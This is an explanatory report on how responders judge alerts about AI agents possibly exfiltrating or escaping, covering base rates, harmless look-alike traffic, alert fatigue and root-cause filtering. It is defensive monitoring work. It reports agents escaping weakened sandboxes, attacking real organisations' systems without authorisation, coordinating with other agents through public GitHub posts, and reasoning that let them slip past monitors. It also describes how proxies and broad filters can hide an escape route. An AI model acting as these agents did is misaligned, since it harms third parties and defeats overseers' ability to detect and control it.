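A cache stores copies of data it has fetched so that later requests are faster. A package proxy is a cache for software packages. Programs inside a company request packages from the proxy, which downloads any it lacks from the internet. Some proxies also download files that nobody has just requested.

The best-documented example is the public proxy for Google's programming language Go. *Google has been DDoSing SourceHut for over a year* (DeVault, 2022) compares the proxy's traffic to a denial-of-service attack, an attempt to overwhelm a site with requests. DeVault, who founded the code-hosting site SourceHut, counted 4,774 requests from the proxy among the site's last 100,000, a span of about two and a half hours. Each one copied a complete repository, and they came in bursts every few minutes. SourceHut (2023) later reported a peak of about 2,500 requests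 an hour from many uncoordinated servers, and said the proxy's requests made up about 70% of its outgoing traffic.

The requests came from the Go module proxy, not an attacker. The Go team's *Go Module Mirror, Index, and Checksum Database* explains that the proxy refreshes recently requested material before its stored copy expires. In a discussion on the Go project's website, the team suspected that these refresh jobs caused most of the traffic, and confirmed that the proxy made a fresh copy each time. The team eventually turned off automatic refreshing for SourceHut. DeVault knew where the requests came from and was complaining about the load. But a monitor that couldn't identify their source would have recorded complete copies of code leaving in bulk for outside servers, at times that matched no user's request.

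When a company's own proxy downloads something from outside, responders can check for a matching request from inside or an entry from a refresh job. A refresh entry doesn't entirely rule out the agent's involvement, because the proxy refreshes what someone recently requested. An agent's request in the afternoon might cause a download that night, even though the agent did nothing at the time.

Caches can hide activity as well. If the proxy already has a copy of a package, an agent can obtain it without a new connection to the internet. The Go proxy may supply a release that its author has deleted, so an investigator who looks for the package at its source may find nothing. Monitoring tools can also cache results, and a tool that reloads last week's blocked connection with today's date makes an old event look new. An investigator can detect that error by the original event number or an exact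 match with the earlier record.

Revoked credentials can keep working for a while because many services save the result of a permission check for several minutes, and some accept a token until it expires without rechecking it. An engineer who revokes an agent's access at 02:10 and sees its token work at 02:14 may think the agent has broken the access system. The token's issue time helps to settle this. If the token was issued at 01:50 for one hour, some services may accept it until 02:50. If it was issued at 02:12, something could still obtain new credentials after the revocation, which is a serious problem. Caching can explain why the older token still worked, but not who or what used it at 02:14.

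### Replication and backups

The ordinary activity that most resembles self-exfiltration in the strict sense is a developer copying its own model's weights. Developers do this whenever they start more servers to run a model. Storage systems also keep several copies of important files and make another when a disk fails, and backup jobs send copies to distant sites. Copying the 244 gigabytes of the larger Qwen model over a link of ten gigabits a second would take about three and a quarter minutes. An alert based only on transfer size could therefore go off every time demand for the model rose.

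A transfer's destination is a better test than its size. But if the weights went to a rented cloud, the address may not show whether the developer controls the destination, because the provider's other customers use the same range of addresses. The responder needs to find out which customer account received the files, then which job made the copy and when someone last changed that job's destination. The job's name doesn't prove that the copy was authorised, because even a genuine backup job can send weights to the wrong place if someone has altered its settings.

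### Faults that people took for intent

The closest documented false alarm comes from Australia's 2016 census. On the evening of 9 August, during a small denial-of-service attack on the census website, staff at IBM, which ran the site, saw an apparent spike in outgoing traffic and feared that someone was taking the data. According to the Parliament of Australia's *The conduct of the 2016 census*, no data had left. The dashboard treated every traffic report as covering 60 seconds, but during the attack the reports covered varying periods. A report covering five minutes of steady traffic would have appeared as one minute of traffic at five times the true rate.

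IBM restored the system at 10:26 that evening, but the Australian Bureau of Statistics kept the site closed, partly because nobody had yet explained the spike. The site reopened on the afternoon of 11 August, about 43 hours after it went down. The attack and a badly configured router had already taken the site offline, so the false reading wasn't the only cause of the closure. But the real attack made the false reading easier to believe. The responsible minister called the reading a "false-positive" the next day in a statement published by the Australian Treasury (2016).

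A fault in message delivery can make a model seem to act on its own. In September 2024, a user posted a conversation in which ChatGPT seemed to have written first, and Tech.co's *OpenAI Responds to ChatGPT ‘Coming Alive’ Fears* (2024) covered the excitement that followed. Laptop Mag's *ChatGPT is doing something strange, and it could change AI chatbots forever* (2024) reported OpenAI's explanation that the model was responding to a message that hadn't sent properly and appeared blank, so it gave a generic reply or used what it had stored about the user. The user saw a reply, sometimes a personal one, with no visible request before it. A server log would have shown whether a request had come in.

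In other cases, people suspected the company rather than the model. During August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse, and some accused Anthropic of degrading them deliberately. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the company traced the problem to three separate faults that overlapped in time. Willison (2025), a software developer's blog, quotes Anthropic's dates for two of them. One affected some Claude Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September and got worse from 29 August. Another affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic's incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), marked the matter resolved on 17 September.

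Similarly, three changes, including the reasoning bug, made Claude Code worse at various times between early March and late April 2026. Each change affected different users, and together they looked like a broad decline. Anthropic again denied degrading its models on purpose. A responder who looks for one cause behind a night of odd events can likewise mistake a retry, an old token and a reassigned address for a plan.

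None of these cases was a false alarm about an AI system copying its own weights, and there seems to be no published example of one. That isn't evidence that such false alarms are rare, since companies have little reason to publish them.

### When the proxy is also the way out

A package proxy can reach the internet when a sandbox can't, so an agent could escape through it. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, the agents used a package proxy as part of their route. Responders who know that a proxy often downloads things by itself could dismiss the traffic that matters most. Finding a refresh job, retry setting or backup schedule shows only that it could have caused a connection.

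Responders can check these explanations against the logs. If the hypothetical 02:14 connection was a retry, there should be an earlier attempt to send the same data to the same address. If another program had been given the agent's network address, the address log should show the change before 02:14. If the records are complete, including any delayed logs, and show no earlier attempt, the responder should drop the retry explanation, even if the upload program retries failed requests every night.

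## How rare real cases are and what that does to an alert's meaning

Checking each explanation against the logs can take hours, so the responder needs a rough idea at the start of how likely the alert is to be genuine. That depends heavily on how often the harmful event happens. If it almost never happens, most alerts for it will be false positives, even when the monitor is good.

### The arithmetic in whole numbers

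Suppose a company runs 100,000 agents in a month, and ten of them reach systems they have no permission to use, a base rate of ten in 100,000. The company's monitor raises an alert for nine of the ten, a detection rate of 90%. It also raises an alert for 1% of the 99,990 harmless runs (its false-positive rate), which makes about 1,000 false alerts. The responders receive about 1,009 alerts that month, and nine are genuine, or about one in 112.

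In this example, 99% of alerts are wrong even though the false-positive rate is 1%, because that rate is the share of harmless runs that trigger an alert, not the share of alerts that are wrong.

The monitor raised no alert on the other 98,991 runs and was wrong about only one of them. This is less impressive than it looks, because a monitor that never raised an alert would be right about 99,990 runs out of 100,000.

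Bayes' theorem gives the same result for any set of numbers. If $p$ is the base rate, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, the probability that an alert is genuine is

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

The numerator is the share of all runs that are harmful and raise an alert, and the denominator is the share that raise an alert for any reason. Here, dividing 0.00009 by 0.010089 gives 0.9%.

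For quick work it is easier to use odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{harm} \mid \text{alert})}{P(\text{no harm} \mid \text{alert})} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{d}{f}$$

The last fraction, $d/f$, is the alert's likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable the alert is if the harmful event happened than if it didn't. This monitor's ratio is 90, so an alert multiplies the odds of a harmful event by 90, from 1:9,999 to about 1:111. For an alert to make the odds even at the same detection rate, the company would have to cut false positives to about one in 11,000 harmless runs.

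A second piece of evidence multiplies the odds again. If another record also favours the harmful explanation by a factor of 90, the probability rises from 0.9% to about 45%. This works only if the two pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that under either explanation, seeing one doesn't change the chance of seeing the other. Two alerts that different tools computed from the same flow record aren't independent, so the second adds almost nothing.

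### Axelsson's argument and the replies to it

The base-rate fallacy is judging a test result without considering how common the condition is. Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) works out its consequences for software that watches computers for break-ins. It begins with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

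He then imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users. It produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each of which affects ten records. One record in 50,000 therefore belongs to an intrusion. He calculated what share of alerts would be genuine for detectors of different quality:

| False-positive rate | Detection rate | Share of alerts that are genuine |
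|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 66% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 70% | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 2% |

Axelsson counted every ten records as one event, which makes 100,000 events a day. At that volume, the first two rows give about one false alert a day, and the last gives about a hundred. Missing three intrusions in ten hardly changes how far the site's security officer can trust an alert, but a hundredfold rise in the false-positive rate makes alerts nearly worthless. He concluded that a detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks.

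He compared published test results with this standard and found that several detectors had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high. At his imaginary site, between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alerts would have been genuine. The best detectors came close to the standard, though he doubted how well their results would carry over to real networks.

Axelsson himself raised some of the objections to his argument. His base rate was a guess, since hardly anyone had published figures on real intrusions. His model also treats all intrusions as alike and equally hard to detect, but someone using a stolen identity for a week would leave far more than ten records and give the detector many more chances. He also wrote that proving detectors can't reach his standard would take as much work as proving they can.

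The base rate of one in 50,000 comes from counting records, but counting accounts instead gives nearly the same share of genuine alerts, as long as every rate uses the same unit. With 24 users and two intrusions a day, each through a different account, the base rate is one account in 12. The false-positive rate rises too. Each account produces about 4,200 events a day, so at one false alert per 100,000 events, an innocent account has about a 4% chance of setting off an alert that day. The 22 innocent accounts together produce about 0.9 false alerts, against two genuine ones, so 69% of the alerts are genuine, close to Axelsson's 66%. It is a mistake to combine a base rate per run with a false-positive rate per log record.

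Acting on every alert wastes effort because so many are false, but ignoring them all makes the detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies instead, in which a responder waits for further alerts before acting. This helps because a harmless user who sets off one alert by chance is unlikely to set off several more. Waiting works better against slow intruders than fast transfers, though. A model's weights could leave over a fast link in a few minutes, and a responder who waits for a second alert might get it after the copy is complete.

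Another remedy is to use the first alert as a coarse filter and follow it with a slower, more careful test. Anthropic did this on a very large scale in 2026.

### What Anthropic's scans counted

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found six runs, across three incidents, in which a model gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In four of them, the model attacked the same organisation.

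That search missed an incident. Anthropic explained in September that it had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts quickly, and that the agent had overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found those runs in August while assembling transcripts for METR. One run, from January, contained a fourth incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public network addresses. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents, made up of seven runs, and no others of similar or worse severity.

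| Group | Size | Runs in the incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in the first review | 141,006 | 6 | 1 in 23,501 |
| All transcripts in the wider search | 481 million | 7 | about 1 in 69 million |
| Transcripts flagged in the wider search | 9.2 million | 7 | about 1 in 1.3 million |

The rate in the second row is nearly 3,000 times lower than in the first because the wider search added one run to the numerator and hundreds of millions of transcripts to the denominator. Most of those transcripts came from settings where an incident of this kind was much less likely. The drop does not reflect a change in Claude's behaviour.

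The first stage looked for internet access, not misconduct, and flagged 1.9% of the transcripts, or one in 52. That figure is therefore not a false-positive rate for misconduct. A transcript in which Claude read a web page with full permission belongs among the 9.2 million flagged. The false-positive rate for misconduct would have to come from the second stage, by dividing the number of harmless transcripts that Claude reported as incidents by the number of harmless transcripts it reviewed.

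The searches also provide limited evidence about the detection rate. The first found three of the four incidents now known, or 75%. That figure is probably too high, since an incident that both searches missed would not appear in the count. The wider search found all four, but a search that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four one time in 16. Anthropic already knew what these four looked like, and incidents that nobody has noticed may be harder to find.

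### The same alert in different settings

Rates are much higher in tests designed to tempt a model. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic evaluation that gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes. Something outside each sandbox would help the model finish its task. Recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases.

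*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, says the evaluation has 26 kinds of flawed sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios, and that the models run without the safeguards of Anthropic's products. The prompts may press the model to hurry or to search widely, but they never ask or permit it to leave the sandbox. The Claude 5.5 models and Claude Mythos 5.2 reached outside, or tried to, in 21 to 32% of scenarios, but used what they found there without reasonable authorisation in only 0.6 to 1.6%. For the older Claude Mythos 5, the rate of unauthorised use was 25.8%.

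The escape rate of Claude Opus 5.5 is therefore either above 20% or below 2%, depending on what counts as an escape. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as much less likely than other recent ones to act outside its boundaries, which fits the lower figure better. A network monitor would record the connection whether or not it counts as an escape, so the higher figure is often the relevant one for the person on call.

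AISI's figures fall between those from these tests and those from Anthropic's scans. AISI found that an agent deliberately given internet access took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs (8.2%) of a cybersecurity challenge. Models seem to misbehave less often during training. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on Anthropic's published account of its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model tried to get round network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%.

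Suppose the invented monitor, with its 90% detection rate and 1% false-positive rate, had watched for the relevant event in each of these settings:

| Setting and event | Base rate | Chance that an alert is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| All transcripts in the wider scan: unauthorised access to real systems | 1 in 69 million | about 1 in 760,000 |
| Cybersecurity runs in the first scan: the same event | 1 in 23,501 | 0.4% |
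| Training episodes: attempt to get round network restrictions | 1 in 2,000 | 4% |
| Cybersecurity challenge with open internet: unsanctioned action | 10 in 122 | 89% |
| Weakened, tempting sandboxes: reaching outside | 21 to 32% | 96 to 98% |

The same alert from the same monitor is almost certainly false in the first setting and almost certainly genuine in the last. The real differences would be smaller, because a monitor's false-positive rate also changes with the setting. Agents told to attack a simulated network legitimately produce a lot of alarming traffic, so a monitor would raise many more false alerts in AISI's challenge than in an ordinary coding task. None of the rows is about self-exfiltration.

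### Choosing a comparison group

The responder to the 02:14 alert has to decide which of these rates, if any, applies to an overnight test of a coding agent. The best comparison is with earlier runs that match this one in the factors that most affect the chance of the event, including the model, task, network rules, safeguards and instructions.

According to 杨, Siren tested a notice that told models what kind of sandbox they were in, what its limits were, and that they should stop and report if they lacked permission. The notice cut the share of cases in which models reached outside the sandbox by 68 to 96%, and brought it to about 2% or less for the newest models. A base rate from runs without such a notice could therefore be ten times too high for runs with one.

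The rate of unsanctioned actions in the AISI challenge also varied by model, so the overall rate of 8.2% describes none of the models well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took them in one of its 35 runs (3%), and the other five models took none in their 44 combined runs.

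Narrowing the group makes it more relevant but leaves fewer cases. If the other five models had the same 3% rate as GPT-5.6 Sol, there would still be a 28% chance of seeing no incidents in their 44 runs, assuming the runs were independent. So their clean record is good evidence that they behave better than Mythos 5 in this test, but poor evidence that they behave better than GPT-5.6 Sol. A sensible compromise is to start from a broad group and adjust for the one or two most important differences, recording how much to adjust for each.

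It helps to choose the comparison group before studying the details of the case. The share of runs that went wrong ranges from a fifth in one test to one in 69 million in one scan, so a responder who chooses afterward can pick whichever figure supports their suspicion of the agent or their wish to dismiss the alert.

Past alerts need different treatment from past runs. Suppose that, according to the company's records, two of the last 300 alerts of this type were genuine. That 0.7% is already the probability that an alert is genuine. Using it as the base rate in Bayes' theorem and applying the monitor's likelihood ratio would count the same alert twice and raise the probability to 38%.

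### Why agents' runs are not independent

All of these rates treat each run as an independent trial, but runs of the same model share the same weights and therefore the same weaknesses. When they meet the same obstacle, they often try the same way around it. Four of the seven runs in Anthropic's scans were the same model attempting the same exercise, in which the fictional target had the same name as a real company. One outside partner had built the misconfigured evaluations behind all four incidents. These cases can be counted as seven runs, four incidents or perhaps one faulty supplier, and the supplier may be the best guide to where the next case will come from.

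Agents that share a channel can also influence each other. During the AISI tests, one agent posted public messages on the code-hosting site GitHub, inviting other agents on the same challenge to collaborate and explaining how to reuse the accounts and files it had left there. Later agents found and used them. Some of Mythos 5's nine runs might have stayed within bounds if the first agent hadn't posted. The 21% is correct for the runs tested, but it may be a poor estimate of how often a Mythos 5 agent working alone would go out of bounds.

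Once a responder confirms that one agent found a way out, the ordinary base rate no longer applies to other agents on the same model, task or channel. An alert about one of them is far more likely to be genuine than one in 112. But many alerts at once are not strong evidence until one has been confirmed, because a shared fault also produces clusters of alerts.

### The public record and what zero cases can show

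As of December 2026, there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of self-exfiltration outside a staged test. The replication tests by Air and colleagues were staged. In the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed in 2026, agents reached or attacked other people's systems but did not copy out their own weights. AISI's agents did not try to break out of their sandbox.

The public record includes only incidents that someone noticed and chose to publish. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had detected the intrusions, and Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident in its own files. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that a company's legal duty to report an incident begins only when it knows about it.

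For a company's own records, statisticians have a convenient way to interpret a count of zero. If the event has probability $p$ in each run, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate of an event that hasn't been observed. After 3,000 runs without a case, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. If it were higher, 3,000 runs would produce no cases less than 5% of the time. The rule doesn't estimate the rate itself, which may be far lower or exactly zero.

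To show that its monitor meets Axelsson's standard of one false alert per 100,000 events, a company would have to test it on about 300,000 harmless events without a single false alert.

Applying the rule of three to self-exfiltration in Anthropic's wider search requires assumptions that don't hold here. The search of 481 million transcripts found nothing worse than the four incidents, and a model that had copied out its own weights would surely have counted as worse. With zero cases, the rule would give an upper limit of three in 481 million, or about one in 160 million transcripts.

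The rule requires independent runs, but these ran in batches that shared models and environments. If 3,000 runs came in 30 batches, and all the runs in a batch would behave alike, the company has only 30 independent observations, and the upper limit is one batch in ten.

The limit also holds only if the search would have found every case. If the search finds only half, the limit doubles. The detection rate for self-exfiltration is unknown, and some evidence from similar cases is discouraging. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

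The most serious problem is that runs without self-exfiltration help estimate its rate only if it was possible in every run. The machines that ran Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations had no access to the company's sensitive internal systems, which presumably include the ones that hold the weights. An agent there could attack strangers on the internet but had no obvious way to copy itself. Millions of clean runs of that sort are evidence that the sandbox is well separated from the weights, but they provide very little evidence about an agent that has access to them.

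For that agent, only runs with comparable access are useful to count. If a company has had 1,000 such runs without a case, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the rate of real cases. With the invented monitor, the chance that an alert about such an agent is genuine could then be anywhere from almost zero to about 21%.

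## What studies of security teams found about alert overload

At the invented company, where one alert in 112 is genuine, someone still has to look at the other 111. Large organisations had this problem long before AI agents. They usually give the work to a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches their machines and networks, often around the clock. Analysts who see many false or unimportant alerts can develop alert fatigue, a decline in attention and care. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, traces this fatigue to detection rules that are written to miss as little as possible and so produce more alerts than analysts can handle.

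Most of this research concerns human intruders and ordinary software. Some of the findings also apply to AI agents, but others could mislead a company that used them unchanged.

### Real alarms with harmless causes

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 SOC staff online and interviewed 21 people at seven SOCs, five of them in the UK. The 99% in the title comes from one lead analyst's remark, not a measurement. Survey respondents who gave figures differed widely. One found a real threat in 1 of every 100 alerts investigated, and another in 50 of every 200.

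Part of the difference may come from what people count. Analysts distinguished a false alarm, which has no security event behind it, from what one of them called a benign trigger. In a benign trigger, the tool detects what it was built to detect, but the activity is legitimate or the organisation has decided to tolerate it. For example, one analyst's tools raised a large number of correct alarms about outdated versions of Java, but many companies run these versions and accept the risk.

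False alarms and benign triggers both count as false positives if the question is whether a harmful event happened. The 02:14 connection would be a false alarm if the monitor had attributed it to the wrong machine, and a benign trigger if a colleague had arranged for the test results to go to a partner. A better detector can reduce false alarms, but recognizing a benign trigger usually requires information that the detector doesn't have. One interviewee investigated heavy outgoing traffic from a customer to another company, then found out that the customer had recently bought that company. Another team saw a surge of unusual network traffic from a new security tool that nobody had told them about, and the networking team sitting next to them didn't know about it either.

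This distinction may also explain why studies disagree about false positives. In earlier interviews by Kokulu and colleagues, SOC staff did not see them as a significant problem. But in the Oxford survey, 14 of the 20 people agreed that their tools often report events that didn't happen, and two disagreed. Someone who counts only a tool's mistakes will report far fewer false positives than someone who counts every alarm that didn't reveal a threat.

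Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the 99% were benign triggers. Their evidence is thin because it comes mainly from one incident responder, who worked at a different company from the analyst who gave the figure. The researchers also recruited participants through their own contacts, and most of the centres belonged to European security firms. The study shows that analysts distinguish benign triggers from other alarms, but not what share of alarms in general are benign triggers.

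### What overload does to people

The invented company's 1,009 alerts a month come to about 34 a day. If the responders can examine 30 a day, the backlog grows by four a day. After a month, about 120 alerts are waiting, and a new one waits four days to be examined. The team can catch up only by examining alerts less carefully or by leaving some unexamined.

The interviews contain signs of both. One analyst said that when a rule fires constantly, nobody has time to review all its alarms. Another had little respect for alarms that arrive without a reason. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, distrust also leads most SOCs to avoid automatic responses that could disrupt the business.

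Managers at some SOCs can make this worse by judging analysts on how many tickets they close, which rewards quick dismissals. But analysts at firms that monitor other companies' networks fear looking incompetent or incurring fines, so they pass on almost anything suspicious, which shifts the overload to the customer's staff.

Analysts can also learn from experience to be careless. An analyst who closed all 1,009 alerts unread would be right about 1,000 of them, and might not learn for months that the other nine were genuine. If tired analysts dismiss a third of the genuine alerts, the team catches only 60% of harmful events even when its monitor detects 90%.

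Familiar explanations are usually correct, but relying on them can mislead an analyst. In the survey, 58% of respondents said they handled alerts using their knowledge of normal network activity, and 47% used the severity rating. An analyst who has traced fifty alerts to retries may assume the next one is a retry too. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) found that working analysts were often right about which alarms were true threats but had great difficulty justifying their decisions with accurate evidence. That makes their decisions hard for a colleague to check, so a ticket that gives the matching request number is much more useful than one marked "known retry problem".

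Alahmadi and colleagues relied on what analysts said about their own work. They did not measure how many attacks analysts missed because of overload, so the study can't show how large that effect is.

### The alerts at Target

In November 2013, thieves got into the network of the American retailer Target, reportedly with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor. The dates below come from *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a US Senate Commerce Committee staff report that draws on press accounts and expert analyses.

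| Date in 2013 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 28 November | Antivirus software detects malicious activity on a server |
| 30 November | Thieves install software to send card data out, and a detection system made by FireEye raises its first alerts |
| 2 December | Thieves update the software, which sets off more alerts, and card data starts to leave |
| 12 December | The Department of Justice tells Target about the theft |
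| 15 December | Target confirms the breach and removes most of the malicious software |

The thieves took about 40 million card numbers and personal details of up to 70 million customers. The FireEye system could have deleted the malicious software automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues add that Target's SOC in Bangalore noticed the alarm and escalated it to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it.

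Target gave a different account. A spokeswoman quoted in Dark Reading's *Target Ignored Data Breach Alarms* said the team had evaluated the activity and decided it "did not warrant immediate follow up". By that account, the team reviewed the alert but misjudged it.

Schneier (2014), in *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach*, quotes a press report that the alerts came before any card data had left. The first alerts did come two days before the transfers began on 2 December, but it is less clear whether the alerts of 2 December also preceded them. A team with the four-day backlog described above would have reached either set of alerts too late. For the weights of a large model, the time between an alert and the data leaving could be only minutes.

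It is less certain that fatigue caused the mistake. The alert had the generic name "malware.binary", and the Senate Commerce Committee suggests that staff could have taken it for a false positive if the system often raised alarms. But the committee doesn't say how many alarms there were, so the case is only suggestive about overload, though it is good evidence of the harm that wrongly dismissing an alert can do.

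### Tracing alarms to their causes

Security teams can respond to alert overload by hiring more analysts or by finding out what keeps producing the alarms. In *Mining Alarm Clusters to Improve Alarm Handling Efficiency*, Julisch writes that an IBM service division had asked the company's researchers for help with detectors that raised thousands of alarms a day. Julisch's central observation in *Clustering intrusion detection alarms to support root cause analysis* (2003) is that a few persistent root causes produce about 90% of alarms. A root cause is the reason an alarm occurs, such as a badly configured server.

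The patent application *Method, computer program element and a system for processing alarms* (Dacier and Julisch, 2003) describes a way to find these causes. Each alarm is a row of attributes, such as source, destination, type and time. An engineer arranges an attribute's possible values in a hierarchy, from specific to general. For example, a timestamp becomes "Saturday", then "weekend", then "any day of the week".

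Alarms are similar if they share a description only a few steps up these hierarchies. For a group of alarms $S$, the most specific description that fits them all is called its cover. The spread of the group is the average number of steps from an alarm to the cover:

$$\Delta(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{a \in S} \delta(a, \text{cover}(S))$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of alarms and $\delta$ counts the steps, added up over all the attributes. The aim is to find the group with the smallest spread among all groups of at least a chosen minimum size. No known method finds the best group quickly in every large log, so Dacier and Julisch use an approximation:

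1. Copy the log and count how many original alarms each entry in the copy covers.
2. If an entry covers at least the minimum number, stop and report it.
3. Otherwise, choose one attribute and replace all its values in the copy with the next more general ones. Start with any attribute in which no single value is common enough to reach the minimum.
4. Count again.

Suppose a company's sandboxes raise 1,000 alarms about outgoing connections in a week, and the minimum group size is 500. An update checker caused 720 of the alarms. It runs on 180 sandboxes and contacts the same outside address from each one on four nights. Each sandbox has a fixed hour for this contact, and these times are spread evenly over the six hours after midnight.

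| Stage | Source | Destination | Time | Alarms covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original log | one sandbox | one address | one hour | 4 |
| After generalising the source | any sandbox | one address | one hour | 120 |
| After generalising the time | any sandbox | one address | night | 720 |

The method replaces 720 alarms with a single line, "sandboxes contact this address at night". The line still gives a specific destination, a good starting point for an engineer to find the update checker. The method only groups the alarms, so a person has to work out the cause. The method can then search the remaining 280 alarms for another group, perhaps with a lower minimum.

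Dacier and Julisch grouped 156,380 alarms that a commercial detector had raised in a month. Thirteen groups covered 95% of them, and thirteen causes are few enough for someone to investigate each one. About 7,800 alarms remained, or 260 a day. Al-Mamory and Zhang applied a similar method to false alarms in *Intrusion detection alarms reduction using root cause analysis and clustering* and found that most root causes were not attacks.

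The inventors acknowledge in the patent application that the method misses a stealthy attack if it sets off fewer alarms than the minimum needed to form a group. They accepted this because removing the common causes leaves fewer alarms to search through for attacks.

### What a filter can hide

Dacier and Julisch list four ways to respond to a root cause. Staff can block an attacker at the firewall, correct a configuration error, repair a compromised machine, or filter out future alarms that probably have a harmless cause. Unlike the other three, filtering leaves the cause in place and changes only what the analysts see.

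In the example, an engineer could supply the updates from an internal server, so the sandboxes no longer need to contact the outside address. The 720 alarms would stop, and any later connection to that address would be worth investigating. The engineer could instead suppress all alarms about the address. That would also leave 280 alarms, but analysts would no longer be alerted if an agent sent data there. A manager who tracks only the number of alarms couldn't tell these two outcomes apart.

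Past alarms of one type may all have been harmless because they had the same cause, but a new cause can leave the same traces. The 720 alarms are good evidence that this update checker is harmless, but they are not 720 independent tests of whether traffic to the address is safe.

All six runs in which Anthropic's first review found incidents were cybersecurity tests, where alarming traffic is routine and real cases are rare. An analyst who had looked into a few thousand alerts from such tests could easily have found nothing wrong and asked for a filter that would have silenced alerts about all six runs.

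*CORTEX* (2025) describes a system by Turcotte and colleagues that imitates analysts' past actions, closing harmless alerts and escalating critical ones. The paper lists it among several systems that reduce workload with low false-negative rates. But software trained on old tickets may also learn the analysts' mistakes, and a test that treats the analysts' past decisions as correct will not count those mistakes as errors.

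If a company can't remove the cause of a harmless alert, it can at least make the filter narrow. A filter for the update checker could suppress an alert only when the program, destination and amount of data are all as expected, so that an agent using the same address would still raise an alert. The company should also keep the suppressed alerts and have someone check a random sample. If 300 sampled alerts in a row were harmless, about 1% of the suppressed alerts could still be genuine.

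### What carries over to AI agents

Many misleading alerts about agents come from ordinary software faults, such as a gateway that renumbers retries or a monitor with an outdated address list. Engineers can prevent these alerts by fixing the faults.

Root-cause analysis works well when causes persist, but a new model version can change how every agent behaves on the same day. In Anthropic's tests with weakened sandboxes, several newer models made unauthorised use of what they found outside the sandbox far less often than Claude Mythos 5, but the next large change could be for the worse. A filter that depends on how a model usually behaves should therefore expire when the model changes, while a filter for an update checker can remain because the checker does the same thing whichever model is running.

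Permitted work can also look exactly like an attack. Alahmadi and colleagues heard about a customer whose sales of a side table set off an alarm for database attacks because the product's name matched a database command. The rule was poor, but the analysts felt they couldn't switch it off. Companies that use agents for security testing constantly face this problem. The same command may be allowed against a simulated target and forbidden against a real one, so the responder needs the list of approved targets as well as the traffic. Even a list of names may not be enough, since in one of Anthropic's incidents the fictional target shared its name with a real company.

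Grouping alerts helps when hundreds of agents run into the same fault, because responders see one line instead of hundreds. But a large group can still be harmful. A careful human intruder may set off only a few alarms, while agents that share a model or a message board can all try the same forbidden action. Responders should check a few alerts from a large group before attributing it to a fault.

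Citing unnamed sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, published by the news site Axios on 26 September, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were already investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models did things that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The incidents included sandbox escapes, website hijacking and attempts to bypass monitors, but Mills does not list any case of self-exfiltration.

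Some of the episodes came from tests in which the companies were trying to make models misbehave. The total also includes failed attempts, and most of the incidents were not known to have caused harm outside the companies. Mills cites Claude Opus 5.5, which tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in a test where it could not finish the task any other way. At that rate, it would take about 670,000 runs to produce 10,000 attempts. The companies do hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so a total in the tens of thousands is plausible even if misbehaviour is uncommon.

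These provoked episodes resemble benign triggers, because the behaviour really happened but the testers had invited it. Labelling each test run with the behaviour it was meant to provoke would let responders recognise these episodes quickly, but someone would still have to check that the agent did nothing else. At half an hour each, 20,000 incidents would take 10,000 hours, or about a year's work for six people, not counting time spent on false alerts.

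## Tests of whether people and software can tell attacks from look-alikes

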